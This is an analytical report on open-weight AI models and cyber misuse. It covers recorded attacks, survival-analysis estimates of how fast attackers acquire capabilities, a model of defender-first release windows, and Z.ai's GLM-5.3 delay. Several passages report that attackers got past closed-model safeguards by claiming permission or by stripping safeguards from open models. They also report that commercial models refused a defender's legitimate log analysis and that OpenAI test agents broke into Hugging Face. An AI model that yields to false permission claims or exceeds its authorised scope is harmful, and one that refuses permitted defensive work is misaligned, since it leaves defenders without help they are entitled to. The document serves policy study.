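In a June 2024 paper, a group that included researchers at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, an early LLaMA model they had adapted to gather and process intelligence. LLaMA's weights had leaked within days of the model's announcement. Reuters drew attention to the paper in November 2024. The paper shows that the military was interested in such a tool, but not that any unit used it.

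PromptLock is ransomware that uses a language model to write its own code as it runs. Researchers at New York University built it as an experiment, and Google classes it as a proof of concept. It shows that a skilled team could build such a tool within three weeks of a model's release, but it is not evidence that criminals did so.

Criminal chatbots are hard to date because sellers may hide or misstate what they are selling. The security company Cato Networks traced one WormGPT variant to Mixtral. But *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) reports that Kriminal.ai, which promises criminals unfiltered answers, was reselling access to the closed model Grok. The word "uncensored" in an advertisement is therefore poor evidence that a service uses open weights. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes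 another subscription service, Luciferus, which can generate malware. The table includes only chatbots with some evidence of their base model.

The 2026 attacks went much further than LameHug. According to TechRadar, the group that attacked Taiwan's government used eight open models to build a program that found and exploited weaknesses without human direction. It compromised 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The technology news site Tom's Hardware notes that the link to China is only suspected and that the account comes from one Israeli company. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes an operator who divided the work between open and closed models. His most extensive break-in was at a district government in mainland China, where he gained access to health records.

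### From lags to a rate

An acquisition rate is the chance per year that an actor obtains a capability, and the policy model discussed in the next section uses such rates to judge whom a delay holds back. If the chance stays constant over time:

acquisition rate = 1 / average wait

The dated cases other than PromptLock have lags of 25, 16, 10 and 7 months. They average 14.5 months, or 1.21 years, which gives a rate of 0.83 per year. At that rate, the chance of a recorded misuse within a year of release is 1 − e^(−0.83), or 56%. Including PromptLock, a prototype with a lag of three weeks, would raise the rate by almost a quarter, to about 1.0 per year.

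The estimate rests on few cases, and it is also unreliable because it counts only misuse that someone detected. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a search of a year's worth of files for embedded keys and prompts, which found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless leaks, but the search also found MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware to use a language model. Searching for keys works for programs that call a hosted service, but it can miss programs that use the attacker's own copy of a model, which only open weights make possible.

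Another study by SentinelOne looked for self-hosted models that anyone could reach over the internet. MEXC reports that the researchers found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. A SentinelOne research director compared this overlooked use to an iceberg.

The calculation counts the whole lag between a model's release and its recorded misuse as time spent acquiring the model, so it makes acquisition look slower than it was. APT28 may have downloaded Qwen2.5-Coder on the day it was released and spent the next seven months building LameHug or doing other work. The lag also includes the time it took for someone to notice the attack.

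Most released models have no recorded misuse, and leaving them out of the average has the opposite effect. It is like estimating how long light bulbs last from only the ones that have burned out. Including the models with no recorded misuse would lower the rate.

The table is also biased toward short lags for recent models. A model released in June 2026 could be in the table by that December only if someone misused it within six months. This does not fully explain why the lags fall from 25 months to 7, because even Qwen2.5-Coder had been public for more than two years by then, long enough for a much longer lag. Better models may have attracted misusers sooner, and security researchers may have become better at finding them.

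### Counting unfinished cases

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They cannot know how long those patients will live, but leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis uses what the researchers do know, such as that a patient lived for at least three years. Statisticians call such cases "censored", a term unrelated to whether a model refuses requests.

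The same method works for models. Suppose we add six models with no recorded misuse to the four with lags of 7, 10, 16 and 25 months. The six have been public for 6, 12, 12, 18, 24 and 30 months. If the rate is constant, the estimate becomes:

acquisition rate = number of recorded misuses / total time observed

The first four models had a combined 58 months before their first misuse, and the other six add 102 months with no misuse. Four misuses in 160 months (13.3 years) is a rate of 0.30 per year, or an average wait of 40 months. The first four models alone would give 0.83 per year and 14.5 months. With so few misuses, the usual 95% range runs from about 0.08 to 0.77 per year, or an average wait of 16 months to 12 years.

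The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of models with no recorded misuse by a given time, without assuming a constant rate of misuse. At each recorded misuse, it calculates what fraction of the models still under observation remain without one. Multiplying these fractions together gives the estimate.

| Months since release | Models still under observation | Fraction without a misuse at this point | Share with no misuse so far |
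|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 8/9 | 89% |
| 10 | 8 | 7/8 | 78% |
| 16 | 5 | 4/5 | 62% |
| 25 | 2 | 1/2 | 31% |

The model observed for only six months drops out before the first misuse, leaving nine. The two observed for 12 months drop out between the second and third rows. After one year, 22% of the models have a recorded misuse, far below the 56% from the simple average. The final figure of 31% is much less certain because it depends on only two models.

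This corrects for unused models and recent releases, but not for hidden or late-detected misuse. A model that criminals have used secretly for a year still counts as never misused. If researchers know only that APT28 obtained Qwen2.5-Coder between November 2024 and June 2025, they can enter that range instead of a single date, which at least avoids treating the detection date as the acquisition date.

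The result also depends on which models a researcher includes. Adding a thousand obscure models with no recorded misuse would push the rate close to zero without making anyone safer. A group like APT28 also does not need any particular model. To measure how long such groups wait for a capability, researchers would have to follow the groups rather than the models, starting from the day each group began looking for that capability.

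### Whether open weights added anything

Marginal risk is the extra risk a model creates compared with what people could already do without it. Zhang notes that measuring it requires a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

For LameHug, the marginal risk seems to have been close to zero. The model produced standard commands that a competent programmer could have written into the malware in advance. A security expert quoted in eSecurity Planet's *APT28's Toolkit* called the technique "hardcoding with extra steps" and pointed out that it made the malware dependent on an outside service that could fail. Commands generated on the spot are in principle harder for antivirus software to recognise, but nobody has shown that this helped APT28.

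LameHug could also have used a closed model. Google found another experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, that prompted Gemini to rewrite its own code to avoid detection. But Google could disable the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX and train Gemini to refuse such requests.

Attackers have done far more damage with closed models than APT28 is known to have done with LameHug. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to run much of its operation, including rebuilding its malware whenever security products detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from one government authority. Google reported in May 2026 that attackers were going to considerable trouble to get anonymous access to the best closed models. They would be unlikely to do this if open models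 worked as well for them.

Closed models' safeguards often failed too. Cisco Talos examined records attackers left behind when using AI tools and found that simply claiming to have permission was usually enough to get past them. One attacker, however, switched to an uncensored model after the first one resisted, and the uncensored model completed the task without resistance.

The BOSSAI case provides better evidence that open weights can matter. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a lone operator who used 12 AI agents to attack hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped him build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses, and unaltered Chinese open models also refused. He turned to altered models on his own hardware, which complied but worked less well and made frequent mistakes. His agents also skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it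 outside their task. He still broke into universities and emergency services, and stole records that The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) identifies as Taipei ambulance and fire dispatch records.

It is less certain that he needed open weights. The commercial models had responded with requests for proof that the work was legal, and Acronis could not tell whether a forged letter would have been enough. Talos's findings suggest that it might have been. He could also have done some of the work with ordinary hacking tools, without a language model.

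Cost may also draw some criminals to open models. Transmit Security expects them to prefer a small model that runs on hardware they already own to a stronger one that needs expensive processors. But it expects some to keep using stolen accounts, which cost even less.

Comparing recorded cases probably understates the role of open weights, because developers of closed models can monitor how people use them. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. No developer can compile a similar record for a model that runs on other people's computers. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid this monitoring.

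Bans are not always quick. Anthropic describes a case in which criminals used a stolen key to its service for about three weeks. The BOSSAI operator ran his models locally, so no company could ban him from using them. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports that Taiwanese investigators identified three suspects and detained two, but only after the records had been stolen.

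## The withholding model of July 2026: whom a delay holds back

The recorded attacks don't show how long APT28 or the BOSSAI operator would have waited if developers had kept their weights private. Commey built a mathematical model of that wait, in which withholding weights can delay defenders more than attackers. A state agency can steal weights or train its own model, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program usually can't.

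### Four policies and three groups

In the model, a developer has finished an AI system that both attackers and defenders could use. The developer must choose one of four policies.

| Policy | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and offers only a hosted or restricted service |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model now, then publishes the weights with safeguards after a delay τ |
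| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights now, with default safeguards |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights now, with few restrictions |

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, train a copy or use a comparable foreign release. Opportunists have few of these options, so their number depends mainly on how easily the public can get the model. Defenders are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect software and other systems.

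While the developer withholds the weights, a sophisticated adversary obtains an adequate substitute at a constant rate of r_S per year, and a defender does so at a rate of r_D. The chance that someone with rate r is still waiting after t years is e^(−rt), and the average wait is 1/r years. Commey uses r_S = 0.95 and r_D = 0.70 for illustration, which give average waits of about 13 months for the adversary and 17 for the defender.

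The rates of separate routes add up. Suppose an adversary's rate of 0.95 a year consists of 0.40 for theft and 0.55 for all other routes. Perfect security at the developer would then lengthen the average wait from 13 months to 22, but it would not stop the adversary.

### Who loses more access

To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each spends with the capability and gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ. Someone who gets a substitute at time T and keeps it has access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over the random time T gives:

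discounted access = r / (ρ × (r + ρ))

This quantity rises with r. Withholding therefore gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when r_S is greater than r_D.

With ρ = 0.35, immediate release would give everyone 2.86 discounted years of access. Withholding reduces the average to 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, so defenders lose more. The adversary has a 58% chance of finding a substitute before a given defender does.

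A policymaker may care more about who has the capability on a particular date. After t years, release has raised a person's chance of having it by e^(−rt), which is the chance they would otherwise still lack it. After one year, the increase is 39 percentage points for a sophisticated adversary, 50 for a defender, and 100 for an opportunist who would never have found a substitute.

Different rates can reverse the order. If r_S = 0.2 and r_D = 1.5, release adds 82 points for adversaries and 22 for defenders. This could happen if defenders can easily buy a comparable hosted service that bans most attackers. If the model is several times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, adversaries can also gain more despite finding substitutes faster.

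Faster substitution by adversaries therefore doesn't by itself justify release. In a simplified version, where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey derives a tipping point. Let θ be the net advantage of control over release if adversaries could never find a substitute, as a fraction of the harm they would do with the capability from the first day. Release is better once r_S exceeds:

tipping point = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

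If θ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.35, the tipping point is 0.525 per year, which means adversaries take an average of 23 months to find a substitute. If opportunists or irreversible losses make release so harmful that θ is 1 or more, control is better no matter how fast adversaries find substitutes.

### Whether defenders finish in time

Early access protects people only once defenders have used it to put protections in place. Commey assumes that selected defenders have a constant chance per year, k, of finishing this work. A defender-first window succeeds if they finish before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release at time τ.

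The chance that they finish in a short interval dt around time t is k × e^(−kt) × dt, and the chance that the adversary is still waiting then is e^(−r_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up all the intervals from 0 to τ gives:

chance of success = k / (k + r_S) × (1 − e^(−(k + r_S)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that somebody has won by time τ.

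The table compares Commey's baseline with an example from the same paper in which defenders are slow and adversaries fast.

| Length of the window | k = 2.5, r_S = 0.95 | k = 0.5, r_S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | 3% |
| 90 days | 42% | 7% |
| 264 days | 66% | 11% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

In the baseline case, a delay of 264 days, the length of GPT-2's staged release, gives defenders a 66% chance of finishing first. The adversary has a 25% chance of finishing first, and in the other 8% of cases neither has finished when the delay ends. A longer delay can help only in that 8%. Doubling the delay to 528 days raises the defenders' chance of success to 72%, while doubling their speed raises it to 83%.

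In the slow-defender example, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would do no better. Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, because the length of the delay is poor evidence that anyone is safer.

### A check on defenders' speed

A rate of k = 2.5 means that defenders need 4.8 months on average. Project Glasswing, a programme the AI company Anthropic began in April 2026, offers a rough check. Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had already found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that the main limit was now the time people needed to verify, disclose and patch them.

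By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 97, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026), a security site. By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026), an increase of 532 patches in 164 days. If the backlog grew steadily, an average of about 2,980 disclosed flaws were waiting for a patch, so the patching rate was about 0.40 per year, a sixth of the assumed k. At that rate, a 264-day window would succeed 18% of the time, and no window could succeed more than 30% of the time.

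This estimate may be too low, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch and some reports turn out to be mistaken. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones in the company's public ledger. The records are also inconsistent, since Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches at the time. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws.

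Other problems make the estimate too high. It counts time from when Anthropic tells the maintainer, but Garrity calculated that Anthropic had reported fewer than 10% of the findings to maintainers after almost five months. It also stops counting when a patch exists, although a patch protects only the users who install it.

Someone had already patched 18 of the flaws by the time Anthropic reported them. Garrity expects such overlaps to become more common as unreported findings age. Attackers can find the same flaws, so a long queue of unreported ones shortens the head start.

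### Adding up benefits and harms

To rank the policies, Commey subtracts expected harm from expected benefit each year, discounts the result, and deducts a one-time loss for weights that nobody can recall. Harm from sophisticated adversaries depends on the gap between their capability and the defenders', and a large gap causes disproportionate harm. Opportunists add a separate amount of harm each year.

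The table breaks down the baseline totals for three of the policies. The yearly figures for controlled access are discounted averages, because the gap changes as people find substitutes. The units are arbitrary.

| Policy | Yearly benefit | Yearly harm, sophisticated adversaries | Yearly harm, opportunists | One-time loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0 | −1.46 |
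| Safeguarded open weights | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.38 | −1.11 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.52 | −1.96 |

For safeguarded open weights, the yearly balance is 0.34 − 0.36 − 0.24 = −0.26. Dividing by the discount rate of 0.35 gives −0.73, and subtracting 0.38 gives −1.11.

Open release reduces the harm from sophisticated adversaries here because Commey assumes that a wide range of defenders protect each other. An adversary gains 1.10 units of capability from the AI model. Defenders gain 1.05 when controlled access limits them to a small group, but 1.50 when everyone has unrestricted weights. Safeguards that obstruct some legitimate work reduce the defenders' gain from 1.50 to about 1.31, still more than the adversary's. The ranking therefore depends on the assumption that extra users add this much protection.

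Safeguards do well in the baseline even though sophisticated adversaries can remove them. They deter 62% of the harm from opportunists, which accounts for most of the difference between the two kinds of open release. The census of altered models suggests that 62% is optimistic, because a casual user can often download a version without safeguards within days of release.

The ranking also depends heavily on benefits unrelated to delay, such as privacy, competition and local control. If safeguarded open weights provided only 0.08 a year in these benefits, as controlled access does, their total would be −1.85 and controlled access would rank first.

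The defender-first window scores slightly better than all three, at −1.07, with a best length of 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation, because it lies close to the two-year maximum allowed. Defenders' head start can't explain such a long window, since extending the window from one year to 1.72 raises their chance of success by only two percentage points. Discounting is part of the reason. Postponing a loss of 0.38 by 1.72 years lowers its present value by 0.17, to 0.21. That reduction is larger than the window's whole lead over immediate safeguarded release, which is less than 0.05.

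### 2,048 sets of assumptions

Commey tested how much the ranking depends on the baseline by varying 13 inputs at once, including the speed of substitution, the harm from opportunists and the benefits of release. The program found the best policy at each of 2,048 points spread evenly over the chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights were the best policy at 43.6% of the points, followed by the defender-first window (31.3%), controlled access (18.3%) and minimally restricted weights (6.8%).

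Harm from opportunists and the ordinary benefits of release affected the results more than how quickly sophisticated adversaries found substitutes, which is the paper's main subject. Controlled access won at 25.3% of points in the quarter of the range where adversaries found substitutes most slowly, compared with 12.9% in the fastest quarter. Its share rose from 2.5% in the quarter with the least harm from opportunists to 38.2% in the quarter with the most, and fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of release increased.

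Commey then repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges around the same baseline. The table combines the two policies that end with safeguarded weights publicly available.

| Winning policy | Narrow ranges | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights, immediately or after a window | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

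Controlled access won four times as often in the wide ranges as in the narrow ones, although no new evidence had emerged in between. In the wide ranges, it was almost level with immediate safeguarded release, which won at 33.4% of points.

These shares are therefore not probabilities. Suppose a policy wins whenever harm from opportunists exceeds 1.0. If the analyst varies that harm from 0.1 to 1.4, the policy wins at 31% of evenly spaced values. If the range is 0 to 1.8, it wins at 44%. Either figure would be the chance that the policy is right only if every value in its range were equally likely and no value outside it were possible.

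A count of wins also doesn't show how narrow they are. In the reference ranges, 118 of the 642 wins for the defender-first window were by less than 0.01, and in some of these the best window lasted only a few days.

### Constant rates, independence and partial substitutes

A constant rate means an adversary who still lacks a substitute is as likely to find one in the twelfth month as in the first. Suppose the average wait is six months and k is 2.5. With a constant rate, defenders finish first at most 56% of the time. If the substitute always arrived after exactly six months, they would finish first 71% of the time. If defenders also always needed exactly 4.8 months, they would always finish first. The average wait alone is therefore not enough to judge a window.

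Real rates probably rise as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company offered to train a model with the same performance for a tenth of that. Adversaries may also try harder when a model is worth more to them. Commey shows how this extra effort would raise r_S, but treats the rates as fixed when comparing policies.

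Independence is harder to defend, because a single public release supplies everyone on the same day. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyberattack skills. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

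The rule that withholding favours whichever group finds substitutes faster still holds under a shared release, because it uses each group's average time to find a substitute separately, but the ranking of policies does not hold, because harm depends on who has the capability at the same time. Shared releases also undermine the low estimate of harm from opportunists under controlled access, which Commey keeps at 0.02 a year indefinitely, as if no other developer would ever publish a similar model. If opportunists got a safeguarded open substitute after six months on average, the estimate would be about 0.20.

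AISI's gap does not measure r_S, because the time between two release dates can differ from a particular adversary's wait. The adversary may steal a closed model earlier or need months to put an open one to use. The rates of 0.30 to 0.83 estimated from recorded misuse don't measure that wait either. If AISI's gap were used for r_S anyway, average waits of seven and four months would mean rates of 1.7 and 3.0 per year, and with k = 2.5 a 264-day window would succeed 57% or 45% of the time, respectively.

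Commey also assumes people either have an adequate substitute or have none. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on a simulated attack on a company network. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network attack, it did worse than a model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best even then. So an attacker who needs help with one step may have a substitute long before an attacker who wants the whole operation automated.

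Finally, the withholding model assumes that everyone can use public weights immediately, which is doubtful for an AI model as large as Kimi K3. Commey tests this assumption by adding delays of up to nine months between release and effective use. With these delays, immediate safeguarded release beats the defender-first window in the baseline only if defenders can use the weights effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries can.

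### Six quantities nobody has measured

All the baseline values are illustrative. Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would need and that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated actors take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different kinds of defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them;
- how long defenders take to turn access into tested protection that is in use;
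- how many attackers only easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra protection a wider group of defenders produces, and whether it is cheaper to turn the capability into attacks or into defences;
- how often hosted services block legitimate security work, how long it takes to get permission, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

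Project Glasswing provides some evidence of how long protection takes, but only for one kind of defence. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes information about flaws found with AI to government and infrastructure defenders. Gold Eagle could eventually supply better data, but the announcement gave no repair times.

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. The incident shows that a defender with a paid account may still lack the capability when it's needed, though Commey cautions that one incident can't show how often this happens.

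Even with good measurements, a developer would not necessarily choose the best policy for society. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription revenue whether or not it improves security, and that open release can win a company users while others bear the harm from misuse.

### Lessons from software disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program can tell the vendor privately and wait for a patch, but someone else may find the flaw in the meantime. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a public body should wait before disclosing a flaw. A defender-first window involves a similar choice, except that the risk in waiting is that an adversary gets a substitute, not that someone else finds the flaw.

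For Arora and colleagues, the length of the protected period affects how quickly the vendor works and how good the patch is, but in Commey's formula k stays the same however long the window lasts. If halving a 264-day window made defenders work twice as fast, their chance of finishing first would rise from 66% to 74%, but if the shorter window only made them careless, their chance would fall below 66%.

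Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sets deadlines of this kind. It gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the patch if the vendor meets the deadline (Willis 2025). In a trial that began in July 2025, the team also announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product has it and when the deadline expires. The rule allows separate time for writing a patch and for getting it installed, while k combines the two tasks.

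Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against applying lessons from software to AI. Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can absorb it and spread a fix. A vendor can send the same update to millions of computers, but no update can protect millions of readers from convincing fake news. For such harms, k may be close to zero, and a defender-first window would then do little more than postpone them.

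The same framework suggests that publication helps attackers much more if they are skilled enough to use what they read but not to discover it themselves. Commey divides attackers into sophisticated adversaries and opportunists, and this middle group fits neither category well. The BOSSAI operator, who could build a system of 12 agents but apparently relied on other people's altered models, is probably closer to the middle group than to either extreme.

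### Delay as time to adapt

Some writers value delay because it gives all of society time to prepare, including people who never use the model. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that trying to restrict a given capability forever would fail, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. Enforcement would have to cover more and more people, as nuclear controls would if a bomb needed less uranium every year.

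Toner supports two ways of lengthening the buffer. One is to delay wide availability for a limited time, as developers do when they keep their best models private. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation can start sooner.

An early forecast can help defenders more than a longer delay. Suppose defenders start work three months before anyone has the capability, at the same speed of k = 2.5. They have a 46% chance of finishing in those months, and otherwise the usual race begins. With a 264-day window, their overall chance of success rises from 66% to 82%, whereas without the forecast no delay could raise it above 72%. This assumes they can work as fast without the model, which is plausible for stockpiling protective equipment or training a power company's staff, but not for finding flaws that only the new model can find.

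Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case, no decision about future releases could restore the lost time.

Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release to give society time, and sort the work into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier, defence stops an attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Backup power, for example, can keep hospital patients alive during an attack on the electricity grid. Such measures help even if they are ready only after attackers have the capability. Commey's formula counts late protection as a failed head start, so it understates what a delay can achieve against a threat that lasts for years.

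Waiting until everyone has adapted also gives adversaries time to find a substitute. At the patching rate estimated from Project Glasswing, half the work would still be unfinished after almost 21 months. By then, an adversary with r_S = 0.95 would have an 81% chance of having found one.

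## GLM-5.3, August 2026: a two-week delay before the weights

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a coding model that was also unusually good at attacking software. The company offered hosted access first and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. The delay was only three days longer than the one before Kimi K3's weights a month earlier, but Z.ai attributed its delay to the risk of cyberattacks. Baptista and Chen's Reuters report quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

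### What Z.ai held back

Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, and Z.ai reserved the model's most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Ordinary customers could use the hosted model by 18 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by the Italian technology company noze. Z.ai planned to spend the two weeks finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control what people did with the weights once they were released.

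The promised two weeks ended on 28 August, the date usually given for the release. A second article, noze's *GLM-5.3*, says the weights were released on 25 August, but also that volunteers made the compressed copies it found on 2 September in only three days, which fits a later date better.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. All its gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training, which included practice at finding software flaws. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's cyber capability grew faster than the company expected. The table gives Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 alongside those for Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, and Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model available only to vetted organisations.

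| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known browser flaws | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed, out of 869 (six-hour budget) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

An attacker who already had Kimi K3 would have gained little from GLM-5.3 for triggering known flaws, so leak-through during the delay was close to 1. But GLM-5.3 was far better than Kimi K3 at building working attacks, so the delay withheld a capability that attackers could not download elsewhere.

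*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, were already out while the full model's were still due. Anyone who needed only Flash therefore waited less than two weeks.

### 2,436 flaws and fourteen days

On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of flaws found using its models. The ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Some were in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the flaws as high or critical severity.

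By 18 August, according to noze, the ledger had published details of only 53 flaws and kept the other 2,383 under embargo, meaning the finders had agreed not to reveal them yet. More than half came from one Chinese security company, Clouditera, so the total reflects both the models' ability and the large group of people using them.

Nobody seems to have published how many of these flaws had a patch when the weights came out, or how many have one now. The 53 published flaws are a poor guide to the number patched, because a finder may publish an unpatched flaw when a deadline expires or keep a patched one secret while users update.

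Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives a rough comparison. If its disclosures and patches grew steadily between May and November, then by 28 August maintainers had patched about 415 of some 3,680 reported flaws, or 11%. The rate for Z.ai's partners may have been higher or lower, but it would have had to be much higher for most of their flaws to have patches by then.

With the baseline values (k = 2.5 and r_S = 0.95) and a 14-day delay, Commey's formula gives defenders a 9% chance of finishing first. If protection takes 30 days on average, the chance is 37%. The table also gives the result for an 11-day delay, in case the earlier release date is right.

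| Average time defenders need | k per year | Chance in 11 days | Chance in 14 days | k × τ for 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months (Glasswing's patching rate) | 0.40 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 4.8 months (Commey's baseline) | 2.5 | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 30% | 37% | 47% |
| 7 days | 52 | 78% | 85% | 200% |

The last column is a shortcut that works for short windows. When x is small, 1 − e^(−x) is close to x. In the formula, x is (k + r_S)τ, and the k + r_S cancels against the same term in the first factor:

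chance of success ≈ k × τ

The shortcut fails when defenders are fast enough to finish within the window, which is why the last row gives an impossible 200%. It is accurate for slower defenders, and it leaves out the adversary's rate, which has little effect on the result. The baseline chance would be 9.1% if no adversary could ever find a substitute, and 8.6% if r_S were 3, an average wait of four months. Doubling the defenders' speed raises the baseline chance to 17%.

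Doubling the delay to 28 days would also raise the chance to 17%. But a developer can't keep doubling the delay with the same effect, because the chance levels off at 72% and other developers may publish similar weights in the meantime.

These percentages measure the delay against a goal that was secondary for Z.ai, which mainly wanted time to test the model. They are also based on the assumption that maintainers started work on 14 August. If Z.ai's partners had reported many of the flaws weeks earlier, more flaws would have had patches by the 28th.

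Two weeks is short by software security standards. In an April 2026 mailing-list thread, *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Dahlman (2026) notes that the main open-source security lists allow an embargo of at most 14 days, though those lists handle only some flaws. Stanley (2026), who coordinates flaw reports for several large projects, replied that they work to a maximum of 90 days and that the volume of reports was already overwhelming them.

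Sorting the reports takes much of that time. In one search described by noze, AI agents caused 759 crashes across 60 projects. Only 35 still affected the latest versions, and people checking by hand confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes. A better model may produce fewer false leads, but it also produces more reports for the same people to check.

A finished patch takes time to reach users. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Half of them took 19 days or more to get from Mozilla's public code into a release. A 19-day wait that began the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 would have ended five days after the weights came out. Mozilla is fast by industry standards and has since moved to releasing small updates roughly weekly.

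### The closed models' lead

Defenders had more than two weeks to prepare if they could use a more capable closed model. In July, AISI reported that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. It describes this lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

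This lag limits how long a closed developer can protect defenders by withholding a model. If the developer keeps the weights private for two years but a rival publishes equally capable ones after six months, the head start lasts only six months. With Commey's baseline values, a head start of six to ten months succeeds 60–68% of the time, and one of four to seven months succeeds 50–63% of the time. These figures are slightly too low, because the baseline r_S already includes rivals' releases. At Glasswing's patching rate, a head start of four to seven months would succeed 11–16% of the time.

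The lag still measures only the time between two release dates, not how long an adversary has to wait. A particular adversary may get the capability earlier, for example by using a hosted model under a false name, or may need months longer to use it well.

AISI notes that its testers made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so the gap between open and closed models may be slightly smaller than it measured. It adds that the lag may widen if open developers can't repeat the large jump in ability that two closed models made in April. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks but significantly weaker on CAISI's own software-engineering test.

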